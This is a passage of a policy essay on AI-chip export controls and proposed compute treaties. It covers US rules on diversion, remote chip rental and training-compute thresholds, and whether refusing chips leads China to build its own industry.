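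Some of the trade goes through companies whose purchases look lawful. In 2024, US authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large buyer of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into suspected diversion to China (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026). A related question is whether Chinese companies obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that companies with Chinese headquarters need a licence wherever they are, but it did not require genuine data-centre operators to shut down.

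In November the bureau went further and required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster notes an exemption for qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale. The bureau thus judges the risk of diversion by a buyer's nationality. Opening its data centre to inspectors would not exempt a Malaysian company from the licence requirement.

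The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location within six months of the Act becoming law. It would also require sellers to report diverted chips. Nvidia has since developed optional software that can estimate where a chip is. Location checks would also help a treaty body, but buyers may suspect that a chip that reports its location to an American company has other, undisclosed functions. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 and cited the American calls for tracking. A treaty could reduce this suspicion by sending the location data to an international registry and letting buyers examine the software.

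### Renting chips in another country

Location checks do not prevent remote use of chips. A company in a country that cannot import advanced chips can rent them in one that can, train a model there and download the weights. This is the largest gap in any supply rule for chips. Utilities similarly send uranium abroad for enrichment, but inspectors can weigh and track the fuel that comes back, which they cannot do with a downloaded model.

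For years American law allowed a data centre in Malaysia, for example, to rent to a Chinese company chips that nobody could have shipped to China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

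The rule of November 2026 narrows the gap without treating rental as an export. It requires a licence to export or re-export chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the sender knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China or other embargoed countries. It also covers data centres that change customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Because the rule depends on chips being moved, it does not seem to cover chips that have never left the United States.

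The threshold is generous compared with those in the proposed treaties. It allows roughly 758 H100s, which at half speed could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about fifteen days. A Chinese company could therefore rent just under the limit and complete a training run that the MIRI draft would forbid to everyone. It could also rent from several data centres, since the rule adds their capacity together only if the sites are linked.

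The House of Representatives passed a broader measure, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl. It would let the government control remote use of chips as it controls exports, whether or not the chips had moved.

MIRI's draft regulates the computation instead of the customer. A company from outside the coalition may rent chips in a member country, but inspectors monitor the cluster, and the training limits apply to every customer. This is better than a rule based on nationality because it would stop a forbidden run whoever ordered it, and the cloud company would not have to find out who owns its customer. The draft's commentary suggests that the coalition could also ban outsiders from renting if necessary.

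It has two weaknesses. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from other work reliably, which at present they can do only if the operator cooperates. A tenant could also take home the weights from a permitted run, because the draft has no rule on transferring them. Belfield's agreement would handle rental less directly, by having governments collect reports of large foreign cloud jobs. Reporting a job does not stop it, so the agreement would also need a rule against members renting out chips they may not export.

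The American rule also shows how hard it is to agree on supply terms, even within one government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip policy earlier that month. Nuclear suppliers took from 1978 to 1992 to agree on full-scope safeguards. A coalition of chip suppliers would have to reconcile at least five governments with different companies to protect.

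### Whether refusing chips creates a rival industry

Critics of export controls argue that a country cut off from foreign chips will learn to make its own, and suppliers will then have nothing to withhold. Ansari cites a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues that supports part of this argument. In the model, very strict controls speed up the rival's innovation and weak ones let smuggling continue, so the best policy is in between.

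India, for example, lost most foreign help with its nuclear industry after 1974 and built its own reactors, based on the Canadian design. Progress was slow, and by 2008 its nuclear plants had a capacity of only about 4 gigawatts. But India had enough for a weapons programme, and the suppliers eventually dropped their condition so that they could sell to it again.

Supporters reply that chips are harder to make than reactors, and that fewer companies can make them. According to Belfield, each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on a single company. MIRI adds that most AI chips come from a type of TSMC production line that probably only two or three plants have. Belfield also argues that countries cannot get around a refusal by stockpiling chips, because chips become outdated so quickly.

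The 2026 evidence on quantity mostly supports the reply. Four years after the first American controls, China still had only about a tenth of the world's AI computing performance. Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. At about 0.8 of an H100 each, that would be some 470,000 H100-equivalents, less than 3% of the world total. The quality of Chinese chips is more disputed. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in areas such as extreme-ultraviolet lithography, and another that recent Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs. Both can be true, since a good design is of limited use without the machines to make it cheaply and in large numbers.

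Refusing to supply a country with chips can keep it from matching the largest American data centres, but it can't enforce a low limit on training. One thousand H100-equivalents can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days, and Huawei's planned output for a single year would fill 470 clusters of that size. Belfield's point about stockpiles also fails here, because old chips that can't compete at the frontier can still be used to cross a fixed threshold.

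China's membership therefore matters more than its access to imports, because China is the country best able to manage outside the Secure Chips Agreement. The MIRI draft includes China, and its Article VI would put Chinese chip factories under the same monitoring as TSMC's. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production.

Suppliers may lose their present advantage before every tool they want is available. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, and that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, although people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Secure meters are unlikely to be widespread before mid-2032, and by then China might be able to make advanced chips without foreign machines. Suppliers would therefore have to offer chips in return for inspection earlier,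 while inspectors still had to do most of the work in person.
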